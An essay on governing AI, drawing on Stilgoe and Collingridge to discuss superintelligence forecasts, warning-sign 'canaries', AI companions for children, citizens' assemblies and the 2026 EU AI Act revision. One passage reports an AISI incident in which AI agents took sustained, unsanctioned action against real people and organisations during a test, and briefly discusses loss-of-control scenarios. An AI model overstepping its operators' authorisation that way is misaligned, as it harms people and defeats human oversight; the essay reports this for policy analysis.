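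Preparing for superintelligence is only anticipation if it considers several futures. Someone who plans around a single predicted catastrophe is doing what Stilgoe objects to. Predictions of superintelligence could also work like Collingridge's hedging circle, in which energy planners helped make their own forecasts come true. A company that expects a dangerous rival to build superintelligence may try to build it first, and so bring it closer.

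### The arguments and the forecasts

AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes this habit partly to the vagueness of the field's core theories. Bareis and colleagues wanted to know whether peer-reviewed work on existential risk is more carefully reasoned. They searched two academic databases, found 233 items and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and items that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

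Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, then moved to a poorly defined "artificial general intelligence" without much explanation. Precise-looking probabilities were common. One paper gave a 5% chance of such AI within a few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise.

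The review is fairly good evidence that the arguments in the academic literature were bad, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The researchers ran their search in September 2024, so the papers they found don't reflect anything that has happened since. They also left out the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place.

One of the few papers they praise is by Thorstad, who pointed to slowing hardware progress and falling research productivity. He wrote that runaway growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad was asking what we should believe, which is compatible with Price's rule about what we should guard against. People can guard against an event without believing it will happen, as they do when they insure their houses against fire.

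Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He reports that his own March 2025 estimates of AI capabilities at the end of 2026, which assumed existing trends would continue, were also too low.

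Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills. They missed by a lot only on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

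These errors partly support Stilgoe's position. If specialists can be so wrong over 18 months, governments should not build policy around a date for superintelligence. But the errors also count against his 2017 advice, because calling a danger "long-term" is a forecast, and a government that gives the danger less attention for that reason is relying on that forecast. Anyone who distrusts predictions about AI should also distrust predictions of slow progress.

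### How speculative is loss of control?

Test scores measure what AI can do, not whether people can control it. There is some direct evidence on control. The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test the institute ran. In October, AISI published an analysis of one model's harmful conduct.

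So the claim that AI can seriously overstep what its operators have authorized is no longer speculative. An AI that nobody can stop is still speculative, and one that kills everyone is more so. The incident is mainly relevant to the last of the three steps El Louadi describes, and it was much milder than extinction. The rapid progress Todd reports makes the first two steps easier to believe, but it does not show that AI will keep improving itself until it is superintelligent.

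Stilgoe's phrase about an imaginary technology still fits superintelligence, but not the models that AISI tested. A government that makes rules for those models is dealing with loss of control in a technology it already has. In Nordmann's terms, that government is preparing for things that can happen in the world as we know it.

### Early warning signs

To notice when something worse is becoming possible, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest watching for warning signs they call "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They start from the Collingridge dilemma. Their method depends on the order in which capabilities appear, so it doesn't require predicting when they will appear.

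Identifying canaries takes three stages. Researchers first ask experts what limits present AI systems, and turn each limit into a milestone. They ask about limits rather than when human-level AI will arrive, because machine-learning researchers can say what their own methods fail to do, but few have any expertise in predicting that date. The experts then draw a graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The last stage is to pick out the canaries, which are the milestones that have many arrows leading out or that must be reached before an important later one.

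Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts. One of their canaries was flexible memory, which they thought would unlock several other abilities, such as continual learning. They drew the links between abilities themselves, so the example only illustrates the method.

The approach is a reasonable compromise between Stilgoe and those who worry about superintelligence. It takes extreme outcomes seriously but looks for signs of them in existing research. Cremer and Whittlestone also want each sign to prompt public deliberation, especially among the people a development is likely to affect, so that experts warn of it but don't decide alone how to respond. They would rather monitor some false alarms than miss a real one, which is Price's rule on a small scale.

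Cremer and Whittlestone are open about the weaknesses of their approach. A map of what AI still lacks might help developers build it faster. Someone also has to choose which event to watch for, and if only experts choose, the problem of Asilomar returns. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that citizens could help make this choice.

The most serious difficulty is that the method depends on having time between the warning and the event. According to Epoch AI, a single new model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Progress that sudden could outpace a public consultation, which takes months to organise.

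A government could save time by deciding beforehand what it will do when a warning sign appears. The signs that Cremer and Whittlestone propose for human-level AI are all capabilities, but the AISI incident suggests watching how models behave too. For example, a government could decide now that if a developer's model attacks real people or systems during a test, outsiders must examine that developer's next model before its release. The government can write this rule without predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and can relax it if later models behave better.

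## General-purpose AI: public questions, citizens' assemblies and revisable rules

Chatbots spread before anyone had time to study their effects on people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, more than a billion people were using it every month by June 2026, and Google and Meta reported similar numbers for their own assistants. The same chatbot can tutor a child, draft a contract or play a girlfriend. In Parson's account, this kind of variety makes AI a difficult case.

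By Collingridge's standard, any single chatbot is fairly easy to correct. Its developer can change it overnight, and users can switch to a rival in minutes. It would be much harder to undo what people are building on the assumption that chatbots will always be available, such as data centres, staffing plans and ways of teaching.

Stilgoe has published two proposals for general-purpose AI, both in the journal *Science*. One is a set of questions to ask about a technology, and the other is a way for the public to help answer them.

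### The Weizenbaum test

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He later became a critic of his field. In *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI* (2023), Stilgoe takes two questions from him: "Is it good? Do we need it?" Stilgoe says that these questions are hard for computer science to answer, and that the speed and stakes of AI make them more urgent. Stilgoe's test is meant to replace Alan Turing's, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

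IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists the six questions in Stilgoe's test, which are roughly these:

1. Who will benefit?
2. Who will bear the costs?
3. What will it mean for future generations?
4. How will it affect economies, international security and our sense of what it means to be human?
5. Is it reversible?
6. What limits should there be on its use?

The fifth question resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions. The others are mostly about who gains and who loses, which Collingridge said less about.

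IGC Publishing objects that Stilgoe's questions are not a test. A test needs a standard for passing, and two people who apply it to the same system should get the same result. The questions have no such standard, and the answers depend on moral judgements that Stilgoe leaves open. IGC Publishing concludes that the questions are useful for discussing policy but not for evaluating a technology.

That point about the word "test" is right, but how much it matters depends on the case. For example, "nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The operators profit while the person in the picture is harmed, and nobody can recall an image once it has circulated. Almost everyone who asked Stilgoe's questions about these apps would reach the same verdict.

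### AI companions for children

AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner and remember earlier conversations, are a harder case. The answers below are not Stilgoe's.

The companies benefit from subscriptions and the time people spend with their products. Some children benefit too, such as a shy child who wants to practise talking or a lonely one who is awake at two in the morning. The harms fall on children who come to prefer the companion to other people or who get bad advice when they are in distress, and on the parents and teachers who have to deal with the results. The companies bear little of this harm unless the law makes them liable.

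The information problem applies directly to the question about future generations. A child who started using an AI companion at ten in 2023 will be 25 in 2038. Researchers could not report how such children form adult relationships before then, and by that time millions of others would have grown up the same way. Companions may also change what children expect of a friend, since a companion never gets bored or needs anything back.

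A company can reverse changes to an AI companion's software, but it can't undo the effects on children who grew up using it. Withdrawing the companion might also hurt the children most attached to it. This is a reason to set limits before many children become attached.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This rule addresses deception, but a child who knows that a friend is a machine can still depend on it. A stronger rule might set a minimum age for products designed to encourage attachment, without restricting tutoring or homework help. Regulators could make the age limit provisional, require companies to share data with researchers, and lower the limit if the findings were reassuring.

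Some lonely children would lose something they value under that rule. Whether the protection is worth the loss isn't a technical question, and the companies are badly placed to answer it.

### Asking the public

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible" with AI. In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) replies that if AI really is the next industrial revolution, it is too important to leave to technology companies. He recommends citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected, broadly representative group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

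Some companies had already tried to consult the public. OpenAI paid for pilot projects called "Democratic Inputs to AI". According to Landemore, who advised the programme, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for gathering public views. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked 1,000 Americans what principles Anthropic's model Claude should follow. Participants voted on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic" and could add their own. Anthropic used the results to adjust a version of Claude, and this seemed to reduce its biases.

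Stilgoe welcomes these efforts, but says the companies are "interested in questions of design, not regulation". They would like society to agree on a set of values to align their systems with, but he says politics is rarely that neat. The 1,000 Americans in the exercise, for example, could have asked for Claude to be careful with children, but they could not have stopped another company from selling children AI companions.

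Later events mostly support him. Landemore writes that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, its statement of the principles the model should follow. A small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public. Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, but this was closer to a survey than to deliberation, because each person talked to a machine rather than to other people. Claude's users are also not a random sample of the people it affects.

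Still, Stilgoe's distinction can be taken too far. A design decision in a product with a billion users can affect more people than most laws do. The 1,000 Americans changed how a real model behaved, which is more than many official consultations achieve. But Anthropic could drop the participants' principles whenever it liked.

### Responsible AI UK

Stilgoe has also had public money to pursue these ideas. He is in the leadership team of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a five-year research programme led by the University of Southampton, and chairs its group on public participation. The programme's £31 million comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. The public participation group argues on its RAi UK page that research on public attitudes has to enter "early in the policy development cycle" to affect policy.

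The programme had put over £17 million into projects by the time of *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). Its researchers had recorded 157 publications and 36 influences on policy by August 2025, and RAi UK listed 345 publications on its website by November 2026. These numbers measure activity and give little indication of whether anyone builds or uses AI differently.

The next annual report, from RAi UK (2025), has some better evidence. One project, AdSoLve, developed a toolkit for assessing language models in medicine and law. Three NHS trusts piloted it, and the report credits it with reducing the demographic bias identified in diagnostic AI tools by 15%. Another project, led by Andrew McStay at Bangor University, produced an international technical standard for AI that interprets human emotions. Its members then began a second standard, for general-purpose AI that acts as a partner, which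 bears directly on AI companions. Technical standards are usually voluntary, though, so the makers of the worst products can ignore them.

Public Voices in AI is the project nearest to Stilgoe's own proposals. Its researchers reviewed over 300 studies of public attitudes, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and set up a fund of up to £195,000 for four projects with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. They also wrote a guide for organisations that want to involve the public. A panel of ordinary people advised them. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the panel's members say they are not technology experts but "experts in our own lives", and that this expertise should guide how people build and use AI.

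Stilgoe admitted at the start that the programme looked small beside the money going into AI. It costs about £6 million a year, or roughly $8 million. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) quotes a forecast that worldwide AI investment would be close to $200 billion by 2025, about 25,000 times as much. Investors who have spent on that scale need people to keep using AI, and they have far more to spend on persuading governments than RAi UK does. Collingridge feared this kind of entrenchment, and it was well under way before the first large public dialogues had reported. Even UKRI's priorities lie mostly elsewhere. National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* describes a plan to turn British research into "national advantage", with about 50 times RAi UK's budget.

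### Can deliberation keep up?

Citizens' assemblies have been widely tried, though few subjects change as quickly as AI. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide.

Public deliberation can be slow. In Britain, researchers at the polling company Ipsos ran a public dialogue, with government support, on the AI skills people need for life and work. It began in November 2023 and finished in March 2025. The government published the report, *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), in January 2026, 26 months after the dialogue began, and the skills in question were changing during that time. The report states that its findings do not represent government policy.

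Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and finally a global one could amend or replace it. She prefers in-person deliberation but fears there is no time to start with it.

An obvious weakness of her plan, which she partly concedes, is that the companies would run the first stage, using models whose values often differ from the public's. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme. A consultation run by OpenAI, Google and Meta on what AI is for would repeat the problem of Asilomar on a much larger scale, unless someone independent chose the questions and checked the summaries.

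Speed is also a problem in itself, because understanding other people's reasons takes time. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines officials using AI to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours to meet a deadline. They would get a tidy report, but nobody would have done the work of understanding those reasons. Summarising software also tends to lose unusual views. If 200 people out of 10,000 raise a problem that affects one immigrant neighbourhood, the software may fold it into a general category or leave it out. Weinberg thinks better design could fix some of this, but most public bodies lack the staff to check whether it has.

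A more promising answer is to give assemblies questions that don't change every few months. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists and often secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had already set.

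AI companions fit this division well. An assembly could decide how much risk to children is acceptable in return for relieving loneliness, and that answer would still apply when a company released a new model. Specialists could then work out which products exceeded the limit. The arrangement would work less well if AI changed in a way the assembly had not considered, so someone would need the power to reconvene the assembly.

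### Does it bind anyone?

Public participation usually does not bind decision-makers. Weinberg describes a familiar complaint that citizens make recommendations and then cannot trace any effect. Landemore's global constitution would not be legally binding either. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating. The comparison is fair, but the Declaration took decades to gain that influence, and Landemore's reason for starting with an online consultation was that there might not be much time.

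Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a deeper criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, arguing that reformers put too much weight on random selection and deliberation and should pay more attention to publics that last. An assembly normally disbands once it has reported, so it can't object if a government then ignores its advice on AI companions. A parents' association or a teachers' union still exists, and its members can complain, campaign and vote.

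A permanent assembly would partly meet this criticism. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* described how a one-day event with 99 participants led to a proposal for one in Britain. Most of the groups represented were professional, such as government, finance and the NHS, so the event is weak evidence of what the public wants. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute provides better evidence, finding that 60% of British adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

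A standing assembly could notice when a government ignored it, and could return to a subject as AI changed, but it would have power only if a government gave it some. For example, a law could give it modest power by requiring ministers to accept each recommendation or explain publicly, by a fixed date, why they had not.

### The EU revises its AI Act

Reuel and Undheim argue that generative AI needs "adaptive governance", in which lawmakers set binding minimum standards now and keep revising them. They contrast this with the older approach of leaving laws unchanged for five or ten years. They treat the EU's AI Act as an example of the older approach, because lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the negotiations. They think the Act might have been largely ineffective against those models if the models had become widespread after it passed.

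Ahern (2025) cites Collingridge in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* and recommends foresight, small-scale experiments with rules, and learning from the results. One of her examples is the "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. Small experiments give quick feedback and limit the consequences of being wrong for both the regulator and the company.

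The AI Act has now had its first substantial revision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, reports 423 votes for the changes, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The main changes of date were these:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
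| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification systems and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff, schools use to assess pupils, and lenders use to judge credit. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the revision for a general pause, and other parts of the Act started to apply in August.

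Whether the revision shows learning or entrenchment is debatable, and the reading here is not Stilgoe's. The ban is the clearer case of learning. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), it followed worldwide outrage earlier that year over sexual images that people had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Lawmakers saw a harm, found a gap in a two-year-old law and filled it within the year. That is quick by the standards of the car industry, but they were reacting to the harm rather than anticipating it, and the ban came too late to protect the people in those images. It has not yet achieved much. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began.

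The lawmakers described the postponement as learning too. The text from the Council of the EU says experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest. The technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The official French version, the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), says these delays made the burden on companies heavier than expected, and that the changes should not reduce protection.

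These are respectable reasons, since a company cannot easily follow a rule when nobody has settled what compliance involves, and a large company can afford to guess better than a small one. But the lawmakers had learnt about their own administration, not about how high-risk AI affects job applicants or pupils. The duties had never applied, so the monitoring that Collingridge called for could not have begun.

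The delay also helps AI become entrenched. Employers, schools and lenders have 16 more months to buy stand-alone systems and reorganise their work around them before the duties begin, which will make the duties cost more to enforce. Politics also played a part. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her colleague Michael McNamara said they had preserved the Act's structure while giving companies legal certainty.

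The EU found it easy to act against apps that few respectable businesses depend on, and harder to go ahead with rules where many do. Collingridge's account would predict this, but a ban is also simpler to write than a technical standard, so two cases don't prove much. A second postponement on the same grounds would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment.

The episode also exposes a general problem with revisable rules. A rule that is easy to tighten is usually easy to loosen, and companies have more time and money than the public to lobby for changes. Reuel and Undheim list this danger, regulatory capture, among the risks of adaptive governance. One safeguard would be to require evidence about the people a rule protects before anyone weakens or delays it. The EU could do this before December 2027 by collecting complaints and test results from high-risk systems already in use and asking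 a citizens' panel whether the delay was justified.
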